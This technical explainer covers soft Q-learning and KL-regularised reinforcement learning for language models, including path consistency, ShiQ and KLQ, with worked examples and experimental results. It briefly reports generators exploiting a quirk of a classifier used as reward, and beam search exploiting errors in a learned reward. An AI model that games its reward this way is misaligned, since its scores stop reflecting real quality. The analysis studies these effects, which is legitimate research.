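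With a heavy penalty, the policy can barely change what follows, so a prefix's soft value is close to the reference's average reward, whereas with a light one the policy can steer towards the best completion and the value approaches that completion's reward. Between these extremes, a wide spread of outcomes raises a prefix's soft value. For large $\beta$, the soft value is roughly the mean reward plus the variance of the reward divided by $2\beta$. That variance is 0.75 after B but only 0.25 after A.

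A completion with high reward can make $V(s)$ large even if the reference model rarely generates it. If the reference model assigns probability $q$ to a completion of $s$ with reward $r$, then $V(s)$ is at least $r-\beta\log(1/q)$. At $\beta=0.1$, for example, a completion with probability $e^{-20}$ ensures that $V(s)$ is at least its reward minus 2.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the soft value depends only on $p$, the reference's chance of success from that prefix:

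$$V(s)=\beta\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

Suppose one token in a proof raises the chance of success from 1% to 50%. At $\beta=0.1$, the soft value rises from 0.54 to 0.93, and the optimal policy makes that token about 50 times as likely as the reference does, almost exactly the ratio of the two success rates. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the two ratios converge and the optimal policy approaches the reference conditioned on success.

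Zhou and colleagues point out that two earlier methods used a simpler Q-value, the average reward that the reference earns after each token, and that this doesn't solve the KL-regularised problem in general. In the example, that average is the same after A as after B. At $\beta=0.25$, a policy based on it would write By 40% of the time instead of 95%, and its mean reward would be 1.39 instead of 1.94. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the condition under which token policies built from ordinary advantages multiply out to the sequence optimum. The normalising constants at the individual tokens must add up to the same total along every text. The example doesn't meet this condition at $\beta=1$, where the total is 0.120 for texts that start with A and 0.454 for those that start with B.

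The single average over completions also depends on deterministic transitions. Transitions are deterministic in plain text, but may not be when the model uses tools. Suppose a token calls a search engine, which returns a page worth 2 half the time and one worth 0 otherwise. The policy can't influence which page comes back, so the soft Q-value of the call is the plain average, 1. The formula with the exponential would give 1.434 at $\beta=1$, which would be correct only if the policy could tilt the odds of each page. Zhang therefore restricts the identities that add up token terms along a text to cases where the history determines every tool output. The soft Bellman equations still hold, with $V(s')$ averaged over the possible results.

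### An entropy bonus and a KL penalty

Most of this mathematics comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which has no reference model. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, added a bonus to the reward at each step, equal to $\beta$ times the entropy of the policy's next action, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. They wanted simulated robots to learn all the ways of doing a task instead of one, partly because such a policy explores better and adapts more easily to new tasks. Their soft value is

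$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

with an integral in place of the sum, since a robot's movements vary continuously. Drawing actions from the resulting policy was hard, and they trained a separate network to do it approximately. A language model avoids this difficulty because a computer can sum over a finite vocabulary.

The entropy bonus is nearly a special case of the KL penalty. For a uniform reference over $N$ tokens,

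$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\log N-H(\pi),$$

so the two objectives differ by $\beta\log N$ at every step. When all texts have the same length, the constant has no effect on the best policy. When lengths vary, it acts as a payment for each extra token. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, saw the effect in Atari games. Soft Q-learning with an entropy bonus did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning, while the version with a KL penalty against the uniform policy did worse. They suspected that the gain came from the constant, which encourages longer games. With GPT-2's vocabulary and $\beta=0.03$, which Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, the constant would be 0.32 per token. Ten extra tokens would earn 3.2, or more than three standard deviations of their normalised reward.

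To recover the KL-regularised objective from the maximum-entropy one, add $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ to the reward for each token:

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big]+\beta H(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*From r to Q* uses this form, so its Q-values contain an extra $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the example at $\beta=1$, the Q-values are 0.109 for A and 0.038 for B, although B has the higher soft value. Both conventions give the same policy, but comparing Q-values across papers requires checking which convention each paper uses.

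The added term looks minor in the algebra but matters far more for text. Ziegler and colleagues had already found in 2019 that their samples were gibberish when they used only an entropy bonus. The large vocabulary explains much of this. Suppose a policy is certain of the next token and then moves 1% of its probability elsewhere. If that 1% goes to one sensible alternative, entropy rises by 0.056 nats. If it is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 mostly meaningless tokens, entropy rises by 0.175 nats, so the bonus is about three times as large for noise. The KL penalty for spreading the 1% this way is at least 0.08 nats if the reference gives those tokens a combined probability of one in a million.

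The problem also appears in experiments. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training with a plain entropy bonus made a model's distribution over the first token nearly uniform, with many meaningless tokens near the top. *TRE* (2026) adds that the risk of sampling a stray token accumulates with length. If each token has a 1% chance of being stray, a 512-token answer has a 0.6% chance of containing none. The smallest bonus it tested, with a coefficient of 0.0001, helped with 32-token outputs but not with 512-token outputs.

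Researchers have tried to fix the entropy bonus instead of dropping it. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) attributes the problem to a large bias. It uses a clamped entropy computed over a smaller set of tokens, with an automatically adjusted coefficient, and reports consistent gains over its baselines. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes strong results both with and without an entropy bonus, and concludes that the bonus's role in training language models remains unclear.

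### Two algorithms with one gradient

Q-learning adjusts estimates of value and derives the policy from them, yet Schulman and colleagues proved that with a KL penalty its updates are closely related to those of policy-gradient methods such as PPO. For a single choice, the proof is short. Let a network output $Q_\theta(y)$, and define $V_\theta$ and $\pi_\theta$ from it by the formulas above, so that

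$$Q_\theta(y)=V_\theta+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Q-learning minimises the squared error $\tfrac12(Q_\theta(y)-r(y))^2$. Substituting for $Q_\theta$, the error becomes $V_\theta-R(y)$, where $R(y)$ now stands for the reward after the KL charge. If the samples come from $\pi_\theta$, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(V_\theta-R(y)\big)\big(\nabla V_\theta+\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big)\Big]=-\beta\,\nabla J+(V_\theta-J)\,\nabla V_\theta.$$

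Gradient descent on the first term on the right is the same as gradient ascent on the KL-regularised objective. Gradient descent on the second term fits the value estimate to the policy's current score, which PPO does with a separate loss. Schulman and colleagues extend the result to sequences of choices, with rewards over several steps in the target. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (Richemond, 2017) gives a shorter proof of the same result, which is rigorous for a single choice but heuristic for sequences.

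The four texts make this concrete. Store one Q-value per text, start them all at zero and set $\beta=1$. The policy then equals the reference, $V_\theta$ is 0 and $J$ is 0.5. One step of Q-learning, with a step size of 1, changes the Q-values as follows:

| | Ax | Ay | Bx | By |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient part | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Value-fitting part | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
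| Total | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

The value-fitting part affects the policy here because it raises common texts more than rare ones. After this step, Q-learning therefore favours Ay over By, even though By has the higher reward. Soft Q-learning is "equivalent" to a policy gradient plus a particular way of fitting values, and the value fitting can interfere with the policy gradient when both share parameters.

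The theorem also sets the weight on the value error at $1/\beta$ relative to the policy gradient. In the Atari experiments $\beta$ was 0.01, so the weight would be 100, compared with the usual 0.5. Schulman and colleagues found that a weight of 100 made learning unstable for both methods. When they rescaled the two parts to match the usual setting, the learning curves were almost identical in most games. Brown and colleagues later used the same split of $Q$ into a policy and a value to build an algorithm for language models.

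Another comparison in their paper is relevant to token-level losses that leave out later KL penalties. The policy-gradient methods of the time had the same omission, since they included an action's immediate effect on entropy but not its effect on entropy at later steps. Over 320 million frames of each Atari game, the full gradient performed as well as the incomplete one, or possibly better, even though the researchers had tuned the settings only for the incomplete one. The omission therefore made little difference on Atari, though this is weak evidence about text.

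The two gradients are equal only on average, and only when the samples come from the current policy. If the texts come from another policy, $\mu$, an unbiased policy gradient has to weight each one by $\pi_\theta/\mu$, while the squared error needs no weights. Zhang works this out for the case where $\mu$ is also the reference. Both methods have the same solution if the network can represent $\pi^*$ and $\mu$ gives every text nonzero probability. Otherwise they can reach different policies, because the policy gradient minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ and the squared-error method minimises the average squared log ratio between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$ over samples from $\mu$.

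Q-learning is attractive for text mainly because it can learn from existing samples without importance weights, and generating new samples takes a lot of compute. The one-step target $r(s,a)+V(s')$ is valid no matter which policy wrote the text. Targets that sum actual rewards over several steps normally require samples from the current policy, but path consistency, the basis of the first soft Q-learning method for text, avoids that requirement.

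### Is a language model already a Q-function?

The full title of *From r to Q\** continues "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function", and the argument behind it is simple. A language model's final layer gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning derives its optimal policy from $Q/\beta$ in exactly the same way. So let $\ell(s,a)$ be the logit and set $Q=\beta\ell$, in the convention that includes $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The soft Bellman equation then gives a reward for every token:

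$$r(s,a)=\beta\,\ell(s,a)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)-V(s').$$

The model is the optimal policy for this reward. The paper also proves that the map between rewards and Q-functions is one-to-one. Given a reward, backward induction produces a single Q-function. If two rewards differ, then at the last token where they disagree, everything afterwards is the same under both, so $V(s')$ is the same and the two Q-values must differ. The proof requires a process that never returns to an earlier state, which holds for text because it only grows.

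*B-Coder* (2023), a method for generating programs, had used a similar map to recover a reward from its trained Q-function without further training. This reward was intended to score programs for users who supply no test cases.

The map links rewards to Q-functions, and different Q-functions can give the same policy. Adding 1 to every logit after the prefix A leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax. But it raises $V(\text{A})$ by $\beta$, so the implied reward for choosing A falls by $\beta$ and the reward for whatever follows A rises by $\beta$. The total for each text stays the same, so comparisons of whole texts can't determine how to divide the reward among tokens. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) shows that these shifts don't change the differences between tokens at one prefix,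 which are enough to compute advantages. The arbitrary constants still cause problems when Q-learning starts from a model's logits, and Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) designed the loss in *ShiQ* to remove them.

In terms of the policy, which the constants don't affect, the equations say that the optimum satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

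with $Q$ again in the convention without the reference term. The log ratio of each token is then its soft advantage, which credits the token with its share of the final reward. In By at $\beta=1$, the choice of B earns 0.187 and the choice of y earns 1.046. Together they make 1.232, the reward of 2 minus the prompt's soft value of 0.768.

A given model's logits may still be poor estimates of value. As with whole texts, any policy is optimal for some reward, and *From r to Q\** acknowledges that this implied reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that the stronger claim, that ordinary pretraining leaves a useful reward in the logits, requires the training text to consist of nearly optimal demonstrations, but web text contains a great many mistakes.

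Incomplete training causes a related problem. Suppose a policy for the four texts has learned the right probabilities for the second token at $\beta=1$ but still chooses its first token as the reference does. It scores 0.754 on the objective, close to the maximum of 0.768. Yet its log ratio for choosing B is zero, which would suggest B is no better than A. Over whole texts, its log ratios put Bx 0.33 below Ax, although both have a reward of 0. These log ratios are correct soft advantages for some reward, but not for the one used in training. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) makes the general point that the identity holds for soft-optimal policies and need not hold for an arbitrary model that scores text.

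*From r to Q\** tested how far the theory holds for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with direct preference optimisation to summarise Reddit posts. One test changed the salary in a correct summary of a job offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The log ratios changed mainly at these two errors. The model had therefore learned to assign some credit to individual tokens from comparisons of whole summaries alone. The paper shows only a few such examples and calls the evidence qualitative.

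The second test used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step instead of sampling one. For an exactly optimal policy, the most likely text is the one that maximises $r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so searching for likely text favours high reward, though the text it finds need not have the highest reward, as with Ay, the most likely of the four texts at $\beta=1$. Using five beams raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 posts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The researchers saw this as a sign that the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

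## What did the first soft Q-learning method for text do?

Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021) used soft Q-learning to train text generators from scratch in *Text Generation with Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning*, revised the following year as *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*. They describe their method as the first adaptation of soft Q-learning to text generation. That claim needs some qualification, since Jaques and colleagues had already used Q-learning with a KL penalty for sequences such as melodies. Guo and Tan's method was new in using path consistency, an equation that lets the final reward train every position in a text directly.

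"Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data" (2022) presents a method for training text generators when good examples are scarce. Text generators are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of every token in a set of example texts, so the examples need to be good. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, but both of its main families had trouble with text. A policy-gradient method that starts from random parameters samples gibberish, nearly all of which gets no reward, so it has little to learn from. Researchers therefore trained with maximum likelihood first and added policy gradients afterwards, often for small gains.

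Q-learning can learn from existing texts, but the reward arrives only at the end. At every earlier position, the network's Q-value is trained towards another of its own estimates. This is called bootstrapping, and it spreads errors in one estimate to the others. Each update also corrects the Q-value of only one token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A method that learns only from a fixed dataset also depends heavily on its quality.

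### One equation for every path

At the optimum, as the soft Bellman equations imply, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a token equals $Q-V$, and $Q$ is the token's reward plus the soft value of the text that results. Eliminating $Q$ gives

$$V(s_t)=r_t-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_{t+1}).$$

This holds for every possible next token, including those that the optimal policy almost never chooses. Now replace $V(s_{t+1})$ using the same equation one position later, and continue to the end of the text, where the value is zero. The intermediate values cancel:

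$$V(s_t)=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\left[r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}\right].$$

*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum et al., 2017) derived this path consistency for an entropy bonus, where $\log\pi^*$ replaces the log ratio. A few months later, *Trust-PCL* (Nachum et al., 2017) extended it to a KL penalty. The reference was a lagging average of the policy's own parameters, so the penalty slowed the policy's movement without tying it to one fixed model.

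The four-text example confirms the equation. With $\beta=1$ and the whole text as the path:

| Text | Reward | π* | π_ref | log(π*/π_ref) | Reward minus log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0 | 0.139 | 0.3 | −0.768 | 0.768 |
| Ay | 1 | 0.379 | 0.3 | 0.232 | 0.768 |
| Bx | 0 | 0.139 | 0.3 | −0.768 | 0.768 |
| By | 2 | 0.343 | 0.1 | 1.232 | 0.768 |

For "By", the calculation is $2-\ln(0.343/0.1)=0.768$, which is the soft value of the prompt. The other three texts give the same number. If the policy weren't optimal, the four numbers would not all be equal. With the reference policy, for example, all the log ratios are zero, so the last column would be 0, 1, 0 and 2.

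Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse: a policy and a value function that satisfy the one-step equation for every state and every action must be the optimal ones. For text, this follows from solving the equation for $\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$ and requiring these probabilities to sum to one, which gives the soft Bellman equation for $V$. A program can therefore look for the best policy by reducing the difference between the two sides of the one-step equation.

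None of the terms is an average over the policy's own samples, so the text can come from any source. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts path consistency, which involves only the tokens that occur, with Bellman consistency, which relates the value of a prefix to the values of all possible next tokens. Ordinary Q-learning has no equivalent of path consistency over several steps. It would give the prompt a value of 2, the best reward available, and we can't tell from Ax's reward of 0 whether 2 is right, because Ax begins with a poor choice. In the soft version, the log ratio corrects for that choice.

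Nachum and colleagues used the squared mismatch as a training loss and called the method path consistency learning. It did about as well as A3C, a policy-gradient method with a learned value function, on simple tasks such as copying a string, and clearly better on harder ones such as adding numbers written in base three. It also beat a strong version of Q-learning on all the tasks. Adding just 10 expert solutions to the stored data improved performance considerably on the hardest tasks. A variant that used a single network for both the policy and the values did slightly worse on the simple tasks but was competitive or better on the difficult ones. Guo and colleagues built on this variant because a language model's logits can represent both the policy and the values.

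### Two losses

Guo and colleagues used the entropy form, with no reference policy, and set $\beta$ to 1 by absorbing it into the scale of the reward. The model's logit for token $a$, written $f_\theta(s,a)$, serves as the Q-value, so the soft value is $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{f_\theta(s,a)}$. The values in the losses come from a target network, a copy of the model that changes slowly and that each gradient step treats as fixed. Written $\bar V$, and without discounting, they enter the single-step loss as

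$$\tfrac12\Big(r_t+\bar V(s_{t+1})-\bar V(s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big)^2$$

and the multi-step loss as

$$\tfrac12\Big(r_T-\bar V(s_t)-\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s_i)\Big)^2,$$

where $r_T$ is the reward for the finished text.

Ordinary soft Q-learning updates only the logit of the token that appears in the text. The single-step path-consistency loss solves this problem because its gradient passes through $\log\pi_\theta$, which depends on the logits of the entire vocabulary. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the text contains the first, and its target is 1 higher than the current estimate. With a step size of 1, ordinary soft Q-learning changes the three logits by 1, 0 and 0, while the path-consistency loss changes them by 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2.

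Maximum likelihood also changes every logit, but it always raises the observed token's log-probability. Soft Q-learning instead moves the log-probability toward a target, an estimate of the token's soft advantage. If the log-probability is above that target, the update lowers it, so the method can learn from bad examples without copying them.

The single-step loss still bootstraps from the value estimate for the next position. For the text "By" in the KL form, with all value estimates at zero and a policy that still equals the reference, the error is 2 at the final token, where the reward arrives, but zero at B. The first update therefore gets no training signal from B. Clavier and colleagues point out that if every state had separate logits, a one-step loss would need as many updates as the text has tokens before the reward reached the first token. With the multi-step loss, the error is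 2 at both positions on the first update. This loss still contains $\bar V(s_t)$, an estimate for the starting position, but not one for the next position.

### The training loop

Each round of training starts with two batches, one of texts from a dataset and one of texts sampled from the current model. The program scores the texts, runs the model and the target network over them, and applies the two losses to both batches. After the gradient step, it moves the target network slightly towards the model. For the entailment and prompt experiments, Guo and colleagues found that it helped to start with dataset texts alone and add the model's samples later.

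The scale of the reward determines how much the entropy bonus matters. The code that Guo and colleagues released rescales rewards to the range −50 to 50. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, that is like using $\beta=0.01$ for a reward between 0 and 1. Under the optimal policy, two texts whose rewards differ by a tenth of the range would differ in probability by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Clavier and colleagues later called the target network unnecessary. It takes as much memory as the model itself, which is a serious problem for models with billions of parameters.

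### Learning from bad examples

The task in the first experiment was entailment, which meant writing a sentence that follows from a given one. Guo and colleagues took 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset, and deliberately included many bad ones. The average entailment probability was 50%, and more than two fifths of the pairs were below 20%.

The reward was the sum of three scores: a classifier's entailment score, the log-likelihood of the new sentence under GPT-2, and BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the new sentence shares with the original. The table gives test results for beam search. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest more fluent text. The last column measures diversity as the entropy of the words used across all outputs.

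| Method | Entailment rate | Perplexity | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 80.2% | 5.45 | 5.42 |
| GOLD-s (policy gradient on dataset texts only) | 79.9% | 5.50 | 5.49 |
| Maximum likelihood, then policy gradient | 94.1% | 6.31 | 5.20 |
| Soft Q-learning, single-step loss only | 94.8% | 214.42 | 0.00 |
| Soft Q-learning, full method | 96.2% | 8.42 | 5.58 |

The full method had the highest entailment rate and the most varied vocabulary, though the policy-gradient baseline's text was more fluent by this measure. Soft Q-learning also gave the best trade-off between entailment and diversity when the researchers varied how randomly each model sampled.

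The model trained with only the single-step loss wrote the same single token for every input, so the multi-step loss was essential here. The classifier still judged 94.8% of those one-token outputs to be entailed. Because the same classifier supplied both the reward and the test score, an entailment rate of 96.2% is weak evidence that the sentences are good. The printed samples are grammatical but safe. They leave out detail, which is a reliable way to write a sentence that follows from the input. From a sentence about a man in a suit and bow tie playing with his symphony, the model wrote "a man is playing music." From one about a woman celebrating a strike at bowling, it wrote "a young woman is present."

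In the second experiment, the researchers looked for weaknesses in an entailment classifier. The model had to write readable sentences that the classifier would accept as following from any premise, so the reward came from the classifier itself. Soft Q-learning found such sentences more successfully than the policy-gradient baseline at every level of diversity. The baseline had collapsed to a small set of outputs, and sampling more randomly did little to vary them. Part of soft Q-learning's success came from a single quirk of the classifier, which the model found and used repeatedly. Exploiting such quirks was the aim of this task, but it would have been a failure if the reward had been meant to measure quality.

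### Prompts that steer a topic

In the third experiment, the trained model wrote short prompts to go in front of a sentence opening. A small, distilled version of GPT-2 then continued the text, which was meant to stay on one of seven topics, such as law or space. The reward combined a classifier's topic score for the continuation with the continuation's log-likelihood. Gradients can't pass through sampled text, but reinforcement learning doesn't require them to, because it needs only the final score.

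| Maximum prompt length | Policy gradient: topic score | Soft Q-learning: topic score | Policy gradient: perplexity | Soft Q-learning: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 64.3 | 60.8 | 25.5 | 25.9 |
| 10 tokens | 65.4 | 70.6 | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| 15 tokens | 71.7 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 29.1 |

Both methods scored higher for topic than two specialised techniques that intervene while the language model writes, PPLM (20.7) and GeDi (46.0), although GeDi was at a disadvantage on two topics whose names it split into separate tokens. PPLM's text was the most fluent, with a perplexity of 13.1, compared with 123.9 for GeDi. Prompts were faster, taking 0.07 seconds per sentence, compared with 5.58 for PPLM and 1.05 for GeDi.

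The comparison with the policy-gradient baseline is closer. Soft Q-learning scored lower at 5 tokens and higher on six of the seven topics at 10 tokens. At 15 tokens, its lead came entirely from one topic, computers, where it scored 70.0 and the baseline scored 47.1. On the other six topics, the baseline averaged slightly higher, 75.8 to 75.4.

A version of soft Q-learning that used only dataset texts scored 44.5 with 5-token prompts. Maximum likelihood scored 32.7 and the full method 60.8. The reward therefore helped even without new samples, but using the model's own samples raised the score further.

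The last experiment used two ordinary supervised tasks with good examples, the setting where maximum likelihood is strongest. In E2E, the model describes restaurants from structured data, and in CommonGen, it writes a sentence using a given set of words. With BLEU as the reward, soft Q-learning trained from scratch and was competitive with maximum likelihood. This result gave no clear reason to replace maximum likelihood where good examples exist, but earlier reinforcement-learning methods had usually failed to train from scratch.

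### Where did the fluency come from?

Without a reference policy, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ alone. In the four-text example, the text By then has probability 0.610, compared with 0.343 under the KL penalty, because its low probability under the reference no longer matters. The effect is far larger with a real vocabulary, since meaningless strings vastly outnumber sentences.

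If nonsense gets a reward of −50 and a perfect text gets 50, the optimal policy makes each perfect text $e^{100}$ times as likely as each nonsense string. But GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token strings, so all the nonsense of that length together is about 3,800 times as likely as any one perfect text. There may well be enough good ten-token texts to make up for that. At 20 tokens, the policy would need about $4\times10^{50}$ perfect texts for half of its output to make sense. Under a KL penalty, what matters is the total probability that the reference gives to nonsense strings, not how many there are.

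Guo and colleagues kept this problem under control in several ways. The released code limits the entailment outputs to 10 tokens and sampling to the 50 likeliest tokens at each step. The dataset texts also show the model what sentences look like. Most importantly, the rewards in the entailment and robustness experiments include GPT-2's log-likelihood for the generated text. If that log-likelihood has weight $c$ in the final reward and $g(y)$ stands for everything else, the optimum is

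$$\pi^*(y)\propto p_{\text{GPT-2}}(y)^c\,e^{g(y)}.$$

For $c=1$, this is the tilted distribution with GPT-2 as the reference policy. For larger $c$, the implied reference is a sharpened GPT-2. At $c=5$, a text that is twice as likely as another under GPT-2 gets 32 times the weight. The match is exact only if the score covers the whole text, because a per-token average would weight long texts differently. These two experiments were therefore close to KL-regularised training in effect, and they don't show that an entropy bonus can produce fluent text by itself.

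In the prompt experiment, the language model scored the continuation but not the prompt, so nothing in the reward favoured readable prompts. The model's prompt for computers was "macintoshintoshintoshintoshintosh", and its prompt for military topics was "arms defense battalion battalion cavalry". The researchers didn't need readable prompts, and these worked.

The lack of a reference model also makes it harder to start from a pretrained model. Suppose a pretrained model gives two texts log-probabilities of −20 and −40, and both earn the same reward. Under the entropy form, the optimal policy makes them equally likely, so training pushes the model away from its preference for the first. Under the KL form, the optimal policy keeps that preference. In the 2022 version, Guo and colleagues report that models trained by maximum likelihood were harder to fine-tune in preliminary attempts, and they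 suspect this is because the method reinterprets logits as Q-values.

Clavier and colleagues show that adding the reference to the objective doesn't fully solve this, because the arbitrary constants in the model's logits remain. If the reward is zero for every text, the pretrained model is already optimal under a KL penalty. But if its logits imply a soft value of 12 before some token and 15 after it, a one-step loss still has an error of $3\beta$ there. The first training updates would correct numbers that had no effect on the text, and could damage the policy.

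## How has soft Q-learning been adapted to large language models?

Training a large language model from scratch on a reward would take far too much compute, so a practical Q-learning method has to start from a pretrained model. The model's logits are poor initial Q-values, because adding a constant to every logit at a position leaves the predictions unchanged, so pretraining doesn't set that constant correctly. Clavier and colleagues count up to five networks in some reinforcement-learning methods, which takes an impractical amount of memory when each has billions of parameters. One-step updates are also slow to carry a final reward back to earlier parts of the text.

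### ShiQ

ShiQ, short for "shifted Q", addresses these obstacles by rewriting the soft Bellman equation, $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$, in three steps. If a network outputs $Q$ directly, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$, so generating each token requires both the new model and the reference. The first step instead trains the network to output the logits $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+Q/\beta$. The softmax of these logits is the policy, so ordinary sampling software can use the new model alone.

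The second step makes the pretrained model a good starting point. Write $\ell$ for the trained model's logits, $v_\ell(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantities in the reference. Clavier and colleagues subtract the reference's values from both sides of the equation:

$$\beta\big(\ell(s,a)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)=r(s,a)+\beta\big(v_\ell(s')-v_{\text{ref}}(s')\big).$$

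If every reward is zero and training starts from the reference, both sides are zero and the model does not change. In the earlier example, where a model's logits implied a soft value of 12 before a token and 15 after it, the loss no longer contains an error of $3\beta$. The subtraction is a form of reward shaping, which adds to each reward the change in some function of the state. For a given prompt, these changes add up to the same total along any text, so the best policy stays the same.

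At the solution, each logit has risen by $Q/\beta$ and $v_\ell$ by $V/\beta$. For the four texts at $\beta=1$, the logit of A at the prompt rises by 0.620, the logit of B by 0.954 and $v_\ell$ by 0.768. The constant that cancels in the softmax now stores the value of each prefix, which removes the need for a value network. But the shift can be large. With a 0/1 reward, $\beta=0.01$ and a prompt that the reference solves half the time, $v_\ell$ must rise by 99.3, although most of that change does not affect the text.

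The third step adds the equation up from position $t$ to the end of the text, as in path consistency. For a reward on the whole text, the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{k=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\ell(y_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid s_k)}-\beta\big(v_\ell(s_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)\right)^2.$$

As with earlier path-consistency losses, the texts can come from any source. Each text needs only its own reward, not a second answer for comparison. Clavier and colleagues prove that only the optimal policy minimises this loss, provided that the data cover every text the reference model could generate, which no real dataset does.

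### What ShiQ achieved

Clavier and colleagues compared ShiQ with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and contrastive policy gradient, a method that learns from pairs of scored answers. In this small test, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid and could collect a reward of 4 on the way to a final reward of 3. The agent learned to reach the final square with all three methods, but it consistently collected the reward on the way only with ShiQ. ShiQ's loss included the individual rewards, while the other two methods used only the total for each path.

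ShiQ tests single replies by training a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and scoring its answers to 128 held-out prompts with a reward model. ShiQ matched contrastive policy gradient in both reward and KL without using information about which of two answers was better. DPO reached a narrower range of rewards. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, DPO reached similar rewards but moved much further from the reference model.

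The multi-turn test used BFCL-V3, in which a model has to call software functions over several turns of a conversation. Clavier and colleagues trained on 160 tasks and tested on 40. ShiQ earned more reward than DPO or contrastive policy gradient, which they attribute to its use of the reward at each turn. This evidence is weak because a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points on 40 tasks, and they present the comparison as curves without a table of scores.

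They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the multi-step loss, training failed to spread the reward through the text. Removing the subtraction of the reference's values worsened results on both single-turn and multi-turn tasks. But a version with one squared error for the whole answer, instead of one per token, did as well as full ShiQ on single replies, and a version with one squared error per turn did as well on multi-turn tasks. ShiQ's gain on multi-turn tasks therefore seems to come from matching each reward to the turn that earned it, rather than from assigning credit to individual tokens.

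### KLQ and its relation to PPO

Brown and colleagues avoid the arbitrary constants in a different way, by storing the value separately. Their method, KLQ, defines the Q-value as

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V_\theta(s),$$

where $V_\theta$ is an extra output on the policy network. Shifting all the logits at a position has no effect on this $Q$. At the start of training the log ratio is zero, so the policy starts as the reference even though $V_\theta$ is random.

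KLQ samples texts from the current policy, as PPO does, and then reduces the squared difference between $Q_\theta$ and a target. The one-step error at a token is $\delta_t=r_t+V_\theta(s_{t+1})-Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)$, and the target is

$$G_t=Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)+\sum_{k=t}^{T}\lambda^{k-t}\delta_k.$$

This is called a λ-return. With $\lambda=0$, it uses only the next value estimate, and the reward spreads slowly to earlier tokens. With $\lambda=1$, the estimates at later positions cancel and $G_t-Q_\theta$ is the path-consistency error, which is noisier because it depends on all the remaining text. Brown and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$, which reduces the weight of an error 50 tokens ahead to 8%.

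They prove that these updates match a modified PPO. Suppose each round moves the Q-values a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to their targets and minimises the squared error exactly. The new policy then maximises the average advantage minus

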